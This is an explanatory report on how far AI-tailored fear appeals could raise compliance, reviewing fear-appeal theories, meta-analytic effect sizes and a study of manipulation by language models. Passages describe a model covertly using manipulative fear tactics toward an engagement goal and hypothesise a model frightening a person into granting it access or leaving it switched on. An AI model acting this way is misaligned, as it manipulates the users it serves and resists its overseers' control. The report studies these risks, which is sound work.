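# Individually tailored fear appeals by persuasive AI: how much they could raise compliance

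## What an individually tailored fear appeal is and how AI could deliver one

A fear appeal is a message that depicts a harm and recommends an action to avoid it. Health agencies use fear appeals against smoking, advertisers use them to sell products, and political candidates use them to win votes. Psychologists have run experiments on fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly giving many readers the same text. An AI system could instead talk with one person, work out what they are anxious about, and write an individually tailored fear appeal around that. It is an open question how much this could raise compliance, meaning the share of people who do what the message recommends.

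### The parts of a fear appeal

Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, divides a typical fear appeal into two parts. The first stresses the danger by describing how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to strike this particular person (susceptibility). The second aims to convince the person that a recommended action would avert the harm (response efficacy) and that they are able to carry it out (self-efficacy).

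A reminder to back up files can include all four parts. *What Do Users Have to Fear?* (Boss, Galletta and colleagues, 2015) studied fear appeals for this purpose. Suppose a woman keeps ten years of family photographs on an old laptop. The reminder points out that a repair shop may not be able to recover the photographs (severity), that her laptop has crashed twice this month (susceptibility), that a copy on a separate drive would survive if the laptop failed (response efficacy), and that making one takes a cable and fifteen minutes (self-efficacy). Theories of fear differ on how these parts combine, though each part has a role in most of them.

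Severity and susceptibility are easy to confuse. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) quotes two messages about breast cancer from a 1984 experiment. Both gave the same statistic, one woman in fourteen, but only one added "You also run that risk!" The extra sentence stresses the reader's susceptibility without changing the severity of the disease. Witte describes a warning that failed to convey susceptibility to radon, a gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 US officials announced that 80 million households should test for it. The test was simple and cheap, yet the response was minimal, which Witte attributes partly to people assuming that their own levels were below average. A national announcement could not tell people the levels in their own homes.

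Depicted fear, which is how frightening a message's content is, also differs from experienced fear, which is what the reader reports or shows afterwards. Researchers mostly vary the content and infer the feeling. Of the 248 studies Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, only 71 measured fear directly. The difference matters for tailoring because the same sentence about a dead hard drive will alarm the woman with the photographs and bore someone who keeps nothing on theirs. A tailored message could therefore have mild content and still frighten its reader badly.

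### Tailoring and targeting

Campaigns have long adjusted messages to groups, such as smokers under thirty or parents of small children. Smit, Linn and colleagues (2024) call this targeting. Everyone in the group gets the same text, written to suit what its members have in common. Tailoring means writing a message for one person using information about that person.

Individually tailored fear appeals have honest uses. Johnston et al. study how to personalise fear appeals about information security at work, where many employees do nothing about the dangers because they don't see them as relevant. A doctor who connects a warning about smoking to a patient's own cough is also tailoring a fear appeal.

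### Warnings, threats and manipulation

Fear researchers often call the danger itself "the threat", in the sense that a flood threatens a town. Philosophers of coercion use the word more narrowly. Kiener's *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply with a demand, and coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. In Robert Nozick's influential 1969 analysis, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry, the coercer conveys that he will bring about the bad consequence himself. Someone who warns reports a danger that exists anyway.

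Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, illustrates the difference between a warning and a threat by comparing two lies. Falsely warning a man that a third party plans to attack him resembles fraud, while bluffing that you will attack him yourself resembles robbery, although no attack is coming in either case. Real scams use both kinds of lie. A caller who invents a thief emptying the victim's bank account is giving a false warning, which is a fear appeal. A caller who poses as a police officer and says the victim will be arrested unless he pays is making a threat that relies on the power of the real police. The victim may well feel the same in both cases, and a tally of money lost to frightening phone calls is likely to include both.

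Honest persuasion is harder to distinguish from manipulation when the message is a warning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which the person is free to weigh. Manipulation circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, or deliberately causing false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Appeals to fear are among the study's eight manipulative cues, the tactics in a model's reply that evaluators count as attempts to bypass reasoning. *From Emotion to Expression* (Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner, 2026) reports a more lenient view from communication research, that a fear appeal is not manipulative if the communicator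 uses it with care and includes helpful information.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes among its ordinary examples of manipulation getting someone to focus on something they fear and heightening that fear until they change their mind. But it also says that graphic portrayals of what smoking does are not obviously manipulative, even when viewers learn nothing new from them. So a message is not manipulative just because it stirs up fear. The most usable test in the entry comes from the philosopher Robert Noggle, who considers an emotion faulty if it does not suit the situation, and attention faulty if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. By that test, a fear appeal is honest when the danger is real, the fear is in proportion to it and the recommended action would help. A persuader who tries to produce more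 fear than the danger warrants is manipulating.

The test does not detect plain pressure. A chatbot that repeated an accurate warning every hour might pass, but most people would still call that manipulation.

Tailoring also makes the test harder to apply, because every sentence in a manipulative message can be true. For example, the backup reminder might go to a man with a new laptop and two spare copies of everything, and dwell on lost photographs because his father has just died. The writer chose that subject because the man was grieving, with little regard for the risk to his files. A reader would need to know about the laptop and the father to see this.

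For the same reason, counting a model's manipulative cues doesn't measure their effect on people. Propensity is how often a model uses such cues, and persuasive effect is how much they change people's beliefs or actions. Akbulut and colleagues measure both, but they call the second "efficacy", which is easy to confuse with response efficacy and self-efficacy.

### Four steps, and which of them AI makes cheaper

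To deliver a tailored fear appeal, an AI system would have to infer what the person fears, write a warning that fits, hold the person's attention, and direct them to an action. Con artists have long done this with one victim at a time, and AI's first effect is to make each attempt cheaper.

Inferring what a person fears used to take a questionnaire or a long acquaintance. The case for automating this is older than language models. *One size does not fit all* (1999), an article on printed health materials, already credited new communication technologies with making it practical to collect information from individuals and send them feedback to match. A chatbot may not need to ask, since people tell it their worries about health, money and family unprompted. It may still guess wrong, because people don't always talk most about what frightens them most.

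AI most clearly saves work in writing the messages. A copywriter who wants a thousand versions of a warning has to write each one, or at least assemble it from stock paragraphs, whereas a language model can generate the thousandth as easily as the second.

AI also makes it easier to hold people's attention, because it can reply to them, which a leaflet can't, and one system can hold many conversations at once. In the DeepMind experiments, participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model that argued for one side throughout. But they were paid and the study required the five rounds, whereas people outside a study can leave the conversation when they like.

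AI probably saves the least effort on getting the person to carry out the action. A model can explain how to do it and deal with practical objections, which may strengthen the person's belief that they can do it (self-efficacy), and an assistant with access to their accounts could do part of it for them. But AI cannot stop a bank from querying a payment or a spouse from asking what the money is for.

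Some failures along this chain matter more to the persuader than others. A message that rests on a wrong inference or fits the person badly may still work as an ordinary fear appeal, but it achieves nothing if the person stops reading or never acts. A fair test of tailoring therefore compares it with a good generic warning, since a comparison with no message would also count the effect of fear appeals in general. The DeepMind study does not settle whether tailoring beats a generic warning. Its models tried to persuade people of a position, but Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised techniques to future work.

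### Who might use it

Fraudsters are the obvious candidates to use such appeals. They want a payment or a password, and they need the target to believe the warning only until they get it.

Political campaigns already use fear to win votes, donations or support for a policy. Shankaran and colleagues mention campaign advertisements with ominous visuals, and how US leaders used fear of terrorism after the September 2001 attacks to expand executive powers. A campaign's warnings may be sincere, and many will be partly true, so they are harder to classify than a swindler's.

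For a company that wants people to keep using its product, the last two steps of the chain merge, because continued attention is the action it wants. The model could use fear appeals without anyone at the company asking for them. Akbulut and colleagues tested a model with two sets of instructions. In one, they told it to use manipulative cues. In the other, they gave it only a covert goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. They point out that instructions of the second kind may look innocuous. A company could write similar instructions about keeping users active and learn only later what methods the model used.

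The remaining candidate is a model pursuing a goal that no developer or user meant it to have. It might, for example, frighten a person into granting it access or leaving it switched on. The DeepMind experiments are close to this case, but the researchers supplied the goal.

### From effect sizes to percentages

Experiments on persuasion measure attitudes, intentions and compliance. The difference matters because someone who believes that backups are sensible and plans to make one this weekend may never do it, and only making the backup counts as compliance.

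More depicted fear does not always bring more persuasion. The effect can plateau, meaning that over some range more depicted fear adds no persuasion. A message can also backfire, meaning that it produces a worse outcome for the persuader than the comparison message would have. One possible cause of a backfire is reactance, people's resistance when they feel that someone is trying to limit their freedom to choose.

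One measure of an effect's size is the standardised mean difference, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals differ). Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average d of 0.29 for fear appeals. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person who saw the fear appeal scores higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the appeal had no effect, so the two groups' scores still overlap a great deal.

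For yes-or-no outcomes, many studies report an odds ratio (OR) instead, as Akbulut and colleagues do. Odds are the number of people who comply divided by the number who do not, so 5% compliance means odds of 5 to 95. The odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. Percentage points are simpler. A rise from 5% to 8% is three points.

A standard formula connects d with the odds ratio:

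ln(OR) = d × π/√3

For d = 0.29, this gives ln(OR) = 0.29 × 1.814 = 0.526, so OR = 1.69. If 5% of people would comply anyway, their odds are 5/95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 1.69 gives odds of 0.089, which is a compliance rate of 0.089/1.089 = 8.2%.

An odds ratio of 1.69 does not mean 69% more people, and what it does mean depends on the starting point:

| Compliance without the fear appeal | With it (OR 1.69) | Gain in percentage points | Times as many people |
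|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 8.2% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 29.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 63% | 13 | 1.3 |

The same effect size (d) raises compliance by thirteen percentage points when half the audience would have complied anyway, but by less than one point when hardly anyone would have. Baseline compliance is presumably low when strangers ask for money.

The formula assumes that people differ in their underlying inclination to comply, that this inclination follows a bell-shaped logistic curve, and that people act once it passes a threshold. The multiplier is π/√3 because that is the standard deviation of the basic logistic curve. With a normal curve instead, 5% would become 8.8%, so the decimals are unreliable. A larger worry is that 0.29 is an average over attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so using it for compliance assumes that fear appeals change behaviour as much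 as they change attitudes and intentions. It also measures the effect of fear appeals in general against a comparison group, so estimating what tailoring adds requires a separate d.

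## What theories of fear predict about frightening messages

Theories of fear appeals try to explain why a frightening message persuades some people and puts others off. *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* (Boster and Mongeau, 1984) cites early experiments in which people followed the more frightening message more closely, others in which they preferred the milder one, and others in which the level of fear made no difference. The psychologists who tried to reconcile these results were mostly thinking of messages for large audiences, so it takes some work to see what their theories imply about tailoring.

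An example makes the theories easier to compare. An accounts clerk is afraid of losing her job because her employer has bought software that does much of her work. She mentions this to a training company's chatbot, which urges her to buy a £600 course in data analysis. She complies if she buys it. The threat is severe because she could go months without pay. Her susceptibility is high because the firm has already cut two posts in her department. Response efficacy is her belief that the course would get her a safer job, and self-efficacy is her belief that she can pay for it and finish it after work.

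### Drive theory and the inverted U

In the oldest theory, which Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley set out in 1953, fear is a drive, like hunger, and a drop in fear is what persuades people. As Shen and Dillard (2014) explain in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion*, a frightened reader finds the fear unpleasant and looks for a way to reduce it. If the recommended action reduces it, the relief is a reward, and the reader comes to favour that action. If the fear stays high, the reader tries something else, such as denying the danger or avoiding the message.

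A warning about further job cuts raises the clerk's fear. If she feels calmer when she pictures herself with a new qualification, the course becomes attractive. If she doubts that it would help, she stays frightened, and closing the chat is an easier way to get relief than taking the course.

In *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, Janis and Feshbach (1953) gave high-school students in Connecticut one of three versions of an illustrated lecture on tooth decay. Students who heard the mildest version followed its advice most, while the most frightening version produced no significant change in dental habits. Janis and Feshbach suggested that when a message arouses strong fear and its reassurances don't fully relieve that fear, people become motivated to ignore the threat or play it down.

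Janis later proposed that the relationship between fear and persuasion follows an inverted-U curve. People brush a warning aside if they feel too little fear, and if they feel too much, they are so preoccupied that they deny the danger or explain it away. In between, they are worried enough to take the warning seriously and calm enough to consider the advice. The peak depends on the message, the situation and the person, so Janis described a family of curves. The clerk was already frightened before the conversation began, so a warning of the right strength for a calm colleague may be too strong for her. The shifting peak also makes the theory hard to disprove, because unless researchers know beforehand where someone's peak is, they can explain any failed message as too frightening or not frightening enough.

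Higbee (1970), as summarised by Boster and Mongeau, explained the same curve differently. As a warning becomes more frightening, the harm seems worse but less likely. The clerk may easily believe that she will go three months without pay, but find it much harder to believe that she will end up homeless.

Boster and Mongeau also write drive theory as a chain of correlations:

r(message, attitude) = r(message, fear) × r(fear, attitude)

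Frightening people more effectively helps a persuader only if fear makes them comply. Across 40 studies, the average correlation between how frightening a message was and how frightened people felt was 0.36. If the correlation between fear and attitude were 0.5, an invented figure, the message's correlation with attitude would be 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18. Tailoring should strengthen the link between message and fear, because fewer people would get a warning that doesn't frighten them. If that link rose to 0.6, the message's correlation with attitude would rise to 0.30. But if frightened people resist, so that the correlation between fear and attitude is −0.5, the same tailoring would move the result from −0.18 to −0.30.

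Drive theory describes how fear rises and falls within one person. Shen and Dillard point out that most experiments cannot test this because they measure fear once and compare different people. Their reanalysis of an experiment that measured fear three times favours the theory. This matters for chatbots because a chatbot could keep reassuring a user until she says she feels better, whereas a leaflet frightens and reassures in a fixed order.

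### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Howard Leventhal argued in 1970 that a frightening message sets off two processes. In danger control, people think about the threat and what they could do about it. In fear control, they try to stop feeling afraid, which can leave the danger unchanged. The two processes can interfere with each other, and the message persuades only if danger control dominates.

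In danger control, the clerk would read the syllabus and compare it with ads for jobs she might want. In fear control, she might tell herself that the software will never work and turn on the television.

The training company could lose the sale even if its message leads someone to deal sensibly with the danger of unemployment. She might ask her manager about her employer's plans or find a free course. A public employment service would be pleased with either response, but the company needs her to buy its product. Fear may therefore move people to act without producing compliance.

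Leventhal's theory does not specify what determines which process dominates. Boster and Mongeau call it unfalsifiable because it allows every possible result. Reviewers also disagree about its main prediction. Boster and Mongeau quote Leventhal as expecting mostly positive associations between fear and persuasion, while Shen and Dillard derive a negative one from the theory.

### Protection motivation theory

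Rogers (1975) tried to be more exact about which parts of a message matter. His protection motivation theory began with three beliefs, which people combine by multiplication:

protection motivation = severity × susceptibility × response efficacy

The original theory predicts that if any of the three beliefs is zero, the person has no motivation to act. In 1983 Rogers added self-efficacy, the costs of the recommended action and the rewards of carrying on as before. According to Newcastle University's online review *Protection Motivation Theory*, the revised theory let researchers test the effect of each belief separately instead of multiplying them.

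*Protection Motivation Theory in Information Systems Security Research* (Haag, Siponen and Liu, 2021) describes the revised protection motivation theory as two appraisals. In the threat appraisal, people weigh how severe the threat is and how susceptible they are to it against the rewards of carrying on as before. In the coping appraisal, they weigh whether a response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy) against the drawbacks of acting. They must feel some minimum level of concern before they consider coping. Fear acts only indirectly, by making the threat seem more severe.

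If the clerk does nothing, she keeps her evenings free and saves £600. Her worry outweighs those benefits, so she considers the course. The sale now depends on whether she thinks the course would work, that she could finish it, and that it is worth the money. If she decides she could not manage any training, more warnings may make her feel helpless and even less willing to change what she was doing before. Rogers and his colleagues call this a boomerang effect, and it would count as a backfire.

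The case for seeking out anxious people is much stronger if people multiply these beliefs than if they add them. Suppose each belief runs from 0 to 1. The clerk puts severity at 0.8, susceptibility at 0.9 and response efficacy at 0.3, and multiplying these gives a motivation of 0.216. A calm colleague gives the same scores, except that he puts his own susceptibility at 0.2, so his motivation is 0.048. The chatbot then convinces both of them that the course works better than they thought, raising response efficacy to 0.6. Both motivations double, but the clerk's rises by 0.216 and her colleague's by only 0.048. If people add the beliefs instead, both rise by 0.3.

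The idea that an anxious person is unusually easy to persuade once a good remedy appears assumes that people's beliefs about the threat and the remedy multiply rather than add. But when Rogers himself told 89 undergraduates about a hypothetical danger, in *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals* (1985), their intentions fitted addition much better. The test was small, and people may combine their beliefs differently when the threat is real.

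### The extended parallel process model

*Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) combined Leventhal's two processes with the beliefs in Rogers's theory. The resulting extended parallel process model (EPPM) specifies when each process takes over.

People first appraise the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, the message has no effect. Worthington, in *Fear Appeals*, gives the example of a warning about icy pavements, which a student in Florida would find irrelevant. A student in Alaska would go on to appraise efficacy by asking whether the recommended ice cleats would prevent a fall and whether they are affordable. Perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to reduce the danger or just their fear.

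As long as perceived efficacy exceeds perceived threat, people control the danger and accept the advice. Once threat exceeds efficacy, which Witte calls the critical point, they control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or turning against the message. People with high efficacy never reach this point, so stronger warnings keep persuading them. People with low efficacy are past it from the start. For people in the middle, stronger warnings work until threat exceeds efficacy, and then fail.

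The clerk is probably in the middle. If she thinks the course would help and can just about afford it, a somewhat stronger warning may make her keener to buy. If the warning persuades her that her whole occupation is finished, a £600 course may look useless. For audiences who are already controlling their fear, Witte advises concentrating on efficacy, because they feel threatened enough.

Witte proposed a formula to predict which process dominates:

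discriminating value = z(efficacy) − z(threat)

Each z is the number of standard deviations by which a person's score is above or below the sample's average. A positive result from the formula predicts danger control, and a negative one predicts fear control. Because both z-scores average zero in any sample, roughly half the people will usually get a negative result, however confident the whole group is. In Witte's two pilot studies of students who read about preventing AIDS, 19 of 39 and 67 of 145 had negative results. The formula can therefore rank people but cannot locate the point at which someone gives up. A persuader would have to find that point by trial and error, which is easier in a conversation than in a leaflet.

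These theories all treat the recommended action as important, but they don't settle what happens when a message does not mention one. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish a strong prediction, that a warning without any assurance about the action will backfire, from a weak one, that it will only persuade less. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, note that researchers have tended to treat messages that say nothing about efficacy like messages that cast doubt on it. They expect doubt to be more harmful, because people who hear nothing about efficacy rely on their own experience. The clerk may need no assurance if she has already passed two evening courses, but if she dropped out of both, she will already have doubts.

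### When the reader notices the tactic

A reader may also resist a message because she feels pressured by it. Reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, predicts that people will try to restore a freedom they feel is threatened, perhaps by doing the opposite of what the message recommends. They resist more when the freedom matters to them and when the pressure is heavy. The clerk may care strongly about choosing how to spend her own money, and a chatbot that keeps bringing up job cuts may annoy her into refusing.

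Witte treats reactance as a form of fear control and measured it partly by asking readers whether they felt manipulated. *Perceived threat and fear responses to e-cigarette warning label messages*, a study of 16 focus groups, uses a similar category that includes arguing back and dismissing the source. In the EPPM, people react this way when threat exceeds efficacy. In Brehm's theory, reactance does not require fear, so a confident reader with an affordable remedy could still resist a pushy warning.

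In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) propose that people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and draw on that knowledge when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. Once the clerk sees that the chatbot brings up job cuts whenever she hesitates over the price, she may take the warning as a sales technique and trust it less. But *Regulatory Focus and the Use of Persuasion Knowledge* describes this knowledge as helping consumers respond in ways that serve their own goals, so the clerk might recognise the tactic and buy anyway because she wants the qualification.

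People do not always notice when someone is trying to persuade them. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block argue that people are more likely to apply persuasion knowledge to open attempts than to influence they do not recognise. According to the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000 that people's inferences about a persuader's motive depend on how readily such a motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. A worried reader may have less to spare, but Shankaran and colleagues report that anxiety makes people more cautious and more attentive to messages.

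Tailoring could also either lower or raise the clerk's suspicion. A warning that fits her situation may seem considerate, and she may never wonder why the chatbot chose that subject. But if the warning mentions something she does not remember telling the chatbot, she may start to wonder what else the company knows about her.

### How much more an anxious reader can fear

The theories suggest that a warning matched to a person's existing worry has little room to make the danger seem more severe or likely, because an anxious person already rates it as both. If the matched warning persuades better than a generic one about the same danger, the gain must come from making the action look easy and effective. This argument is an inference from the theories, not a finding.

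In the clerk's invented scores, susceptibility can rise only from 0.9 to 1. If people multiply their beliefs, that rise lifts her motivation from 0.216 to 0.24, while doubling her confidence in the course doubles her motivation. If people add their beliefs instead, confidence in the course still has more room to rise, so the argument holds under either rule. Shen and Dillard describe a similar hypothetical reader, who is frightened before the message begins. The threat adds nothing to the reader's fear, and the recommended action then reduces it.

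Some early evidence supports this. In Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, frightening people about tetanus strengthened their intentions to get a shot, but a specific plan made them more likely to get one. The level of fear did not affect whether they got one, although some fear was necessary. Boster and Mongeau also found four experiments in which more frightening messages had no effect or a slightly negative effect on anxious people. Those effects were weak, and being an anxious person is different from worrying about the danger in the message.

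The argument has weaknesses. Someone who gives the top score on a questionnaire might still become more afraid. In Witte's pilot work, most students rated AIDS as extremely serious whichever message they read, but differences reappeared when she asked them to rank it against other ways to die, such as drowning and burning. Someone may also dread unemployment but think it unlikely, and a warning tailored to their workplace could still raise their perceived susceptibility a good deal. Even if the clerk is convinced that she will lose her job, she may not be thinking about it on a Saturday evening, and a matched warning could bring it back to mind.

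The argument also depends on the generic warning being about something the person already fears. If everyone gets a warning about job loss, which the clerk already worries about, tailoring can add little for her. If the generic warning is about pensions instead, she may ignore it, and sending her one about job loss could make a large difference. Knowing what a person fears is probably more useful for choosing the subject of a warning than for making it more frightening.

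The table sets out what each theory predicts. An asterisk marks an inference from the theory.

| Theory | Depicted fear rises | The threat matches an existing worry | The message offers no workable action | The reader notices the tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive theory with the inverted U | Persuasion rises to a peak, then falls | The reader reaches the peak sooner, so a milder warning works better* | Fear stays high, and the reader denies the danger or avoids the message | No direct prediction |
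| Leventhal's parallel processes | Depends on which process dominates | Either process could grow stronger* | Fear control is more likely* | No direct prediction |
| Protection motivation theory | Persuasion rises if the reader believes she can cope | Little gain from more threat; beliefs about coping decide the outcome* | No motivation in the 1975 version; possible backfire in the 1983 version | No direct prediction |
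| Extended parallel process model | Persuasion rises until threat exceeds efficacy, then falls | The reader starts closer to the critical point, so efficacy information helps more than threat* | Avoidance, denial or reactance if the reader has no confidence of her own | Rejection if threat already exceeds efficacy* |
| Reactance theory | Resistance grows if the warning feels like pressure* | Depends on whether the match feels like help or pressure* | No direct prediction | Resistance if the tailoring seems to limit her choice* |
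| Persuasion knowledge model | The tactic may become easier to recognise* | The warning may seem considerate or suspicious* | The reader may question the persuader's motive* | She judges the motive and the tactic, and may resist |

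## Experiments on fear appeals: average effect, plateau and backfire

Researchers have tested the theories of fear in hundreds of experiments, most of them too small to be conclusive on their own. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average effect of d = 0.29 used earlier to calculate compliance rates comes from the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals, by Tannenbaum and colleagues.

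### How much fear appeals persuade people on average

The team searched for experiments up to February 2015 and found 127 suitable articles, about 9% of them unpublished. These covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In every experiment, one group received a message designed to frighten them, and a comparison group received a less frightening message, a neutral one or nothing at all. Fear appeals worked on average, but the effect was small, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.22 to 0.35.

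Tannenbaum and colleagues' results mostly support the earlier assumption that fear appeals change behaviour as much as attitudes and intentions. They found effects of d = 0.23 for attitudes, 0.31 for intentions and 0.27 for behaviour. The behaviour estimate, from 70 samples, is less certain, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.42. If 5% of people would comply anyway, a d of 0.27 raises compliance to 7.9%, close to the earlier 8.2%. However, some of the behaviour was self-reported, and what people report is easier to change than what they do.

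In the University of Illinois press release *There is something to fear* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the meta-analysis, said that a fear appeal more than doubles the probability of change, although she also called the effect small and warned against treating fear as a panacea. The average effect does not support a doubling. Even the top of the confidence interval, 0.35, gives an odds ratio of only 1.89, and the probability cannot rise by a larger factor than the odds.

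Part of the 0.29 could also come from information rather than fear. When an experiment had several comparison groups, the team preferred one that saw no message. Someone who receives no leaflet about tetanus misses the frightening part, but may also never learn that a clinic offers the vaccine, which a calm leaflet would have conveyed just as well.

The messages frightened people much more than they persuaded them. In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they were, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear rose by d = 1.00 (0.83 to 1.18), while persuasion averaged 0.30. The gap looks even wider for road safety. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found a correlation of 0.64 between seeing a threatening message and feeling afraid, or a d of about 1.7 if the groups were equal in size. Yet in the 27 driving-safety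 samples in Tannenbaum's meta-analysis, the average persuasive effect was 0.11, with an interval that includes zero. An AI system that became very good at frightening people would not necessarily be very good at getting them to act.

### Whether more frightening messages work better

Witte and Allen, in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), concluded that strong fear appeals persuade people more than weak ones. This finding is consistent with persuasion rising steadily as fear increases, but also with a plateau, or with an inverted U in which persuasion starts to fall just beyond the fear levels that researchers tested.

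Experiments with only two levels of fear cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because one team's "strong" message may be another team's "moderate" one. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore used experiments with at least three levels to compare the most frightening message with the middle one. The difference should be positive if persuasion rises steadily with fear and negative if it follows an inverted U. They found a difference close to zero (d = −0.05) and took this to mean that persuasion levels off.

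This is the main evidence for a plateau, and it is weak, because it comes from only 21 samples and the confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24. If 5% of people comply after a moderately frightening message, and the interval applies to compliance, then between 2.8% and 7.5% could comply after a very frightening one. For behaviour alone there are only ten results, and Tannenbaum and colleagues give an interval from −0.63 to 0.56, which rules out very little. When they assumed that all ten results share one true effect, the most frightening messages did slightly better (0.15), but the results differ far too much for that assumption to be plausible.

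Janis and Feshbach's 1953 experiment with lectures on tooth decay is the best-known evidence that too much fear makes a message less effective. A week after the lecture, they counted the students whose dental habits had moved towards the advice and subtracted those whose habits had moved away from it. The net gain was 36% for the mildest lecture, 22% for the middle one and 8% for the most frightening one. Students who heard a talk on a different subject showed no net change. The most frightening lecture therefore backfired compared with the mildest one, but not compared with the unrelated talk.

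Later experiments do not show such a decline on average. Dental health may also be an unusually poor subject for fear appeals, since the 14 dental samples in the 2015 meta-analysis had an average effect of 0.06.

Even if the plateau is real, it only shows that persuasion stops rising as depicted fear increases. Tannenbaum and colleagues could not tell whether the strongest messages made people more afraid without persuading them further, or failed to make them more afraid. If extra fear doesn't persuade, a tailored warning gains nothing by causing more of it. But if more graphic content stops adding fear, a tailored warning might still persuade people further by frightening them in another way, such as with a mild sentence about something they care about. A flat average could also hide some readers who respond better to the strongest message and others who respond worse. A persuader who could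 tell them apart would gain compliance by sending that message only to those who respond better to it.

### When fear appeals work better

A moderator is a feature of the message, the action or the audience that is associated with a larger or smaller effect. The table shows the main moderators from the 2015 meta-analysis. The last column applies the earlier conversion formula to each average effect, starting from 5% compliance and assuming that the average holds for compliance.

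| Moderator | d (95% confidence interval) | Compliance, up from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Message includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 (0.31 to 0.55) | 10.3% |
| Message has no efficacy statement | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) | 7.2% |
| One-time action | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | 10.3% |
| Repeated action | 0.21 (0.14 to 0.29) | 7.2% |
| Message stresses both severity and susceptibility | 0.39 (0.28 to 0.50) | 9.6% |
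| Message stresses neither | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.27) | 6.1% |
| University students | 0.34 (0.24 to 0.43) | 8.9% |
| General population | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.29) | 6.4% |

Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they included an efficacy statement, an assurance that the recommended action works or that the person can carry it out, as most of the theories predict.

The effect was also about twice as large for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, as for repeated ones, such as exercising. Fear appeals may therefore work better for fraudsters, who need a victim to make a payment or reveal a password only once, than for a company that wants people to open its app every day.

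Adding these differences together would be a mistake. Researchers randomly assigned people to messages within each experiment, but experiments on vaccination and exercise may differ in ways that random assignment doesn't control for. Vaccination takes less time and effort than a lifetime of exercise, so the difference between one-time and repeated actions may partly reflect how easy the actions are. The experiments on one-time actions may also be the ones that included efficacy statements, in which case adding the two differences would partly count the same effect twice.

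Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing only how bad the harm would be did not reliably change behaviour (−0.08 to 0.42). Messages stressing only how likely it was to strike the reader did, though the interval barely excluded zero (0.01 to 0.88), and messages stressing both did so more clearly (0.24 to 0.63). The intervals overlap heavily, so these results are only weak evidence that stressing likelihood matters more than stressing severity. This is relevant to tailoring because an AI system that knows something about a person is better placed to say why a danger applies to them than to make it sound worse.

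The difference between students and the general population deserves more attention than it got. The team treated two groups as different only if their confidence intervals did not overlap, and these overlap a little, so they reported no difference. But intervals can overlap even when the difference between two averages is statistically significant. The direct calculation starts from each group's standard error, which is the width of its interval divided by 3.92:

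- Students: (0.43 − 0.24)/3.92 = 0.048
- General population: (0.29 − 0.00)/3.92 = 0.074
- Standard error of the difference: √(0.048² + 0.074²) = 0.088

Students averaged 0.34 and the general population 0.14, a difference of 0.20 with an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.37. By this calculation, students respond more, but the team examined about ten such factors, so one difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Still, 145 of the 248 samples were university students, and the 45 general-population samples averaged about half the overall 0.29, so that figure may overstate the effect on the public at large.

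Women also responded somewhat more than men. The effect rose by about 0.03 for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of women in a sample.

### Whether fear appeals backfire

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that there are no identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. Albarracín made a slightly stronger claim in the University of Illinois release, saying that no data indicate that fear appeals will leave audiences worse off in any condition.

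The first claim is true of averages. The team averaged the samples in each category of each moderator, and no average was reliably below zero. The lowest was −0.11, for messages that mentioned death while asking people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning. Its interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18, so those 18 samples are compatible with a modest backfire, a modest benefit or no effect.

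But an average can be positive while many of the effects behind it are negative. The usual measure of this is I², the share of the variation among results that reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Here it was about 85%, which is very high. A rough calculation shows what that implies:

1. The interval from 0.22 to 0.35 implies a standard error of 0.13/3.92 = 0.033.
2. With 248 samples, the variance of a typical result is about 0.033² × 248 = 0.27.
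3. If 85% of that is real variation, the true effects have a variance of 0.23 and a standard deviation of √0.23 = 0.48.
4. If the true effects follow a normal curve, 95% of them lie within 0.29 ± 1.96 × 0.48, which is −0.65 to 1.23.

On these assumptions, roughly a quarter of fear appeals would produce worse results than the comparison condition. The exact share is unreliable, because the calculation treats all samples as equally precise and true effects may not follow a normal curve. But the fear appeals in these experiments clearly did not all have a small positive effect.

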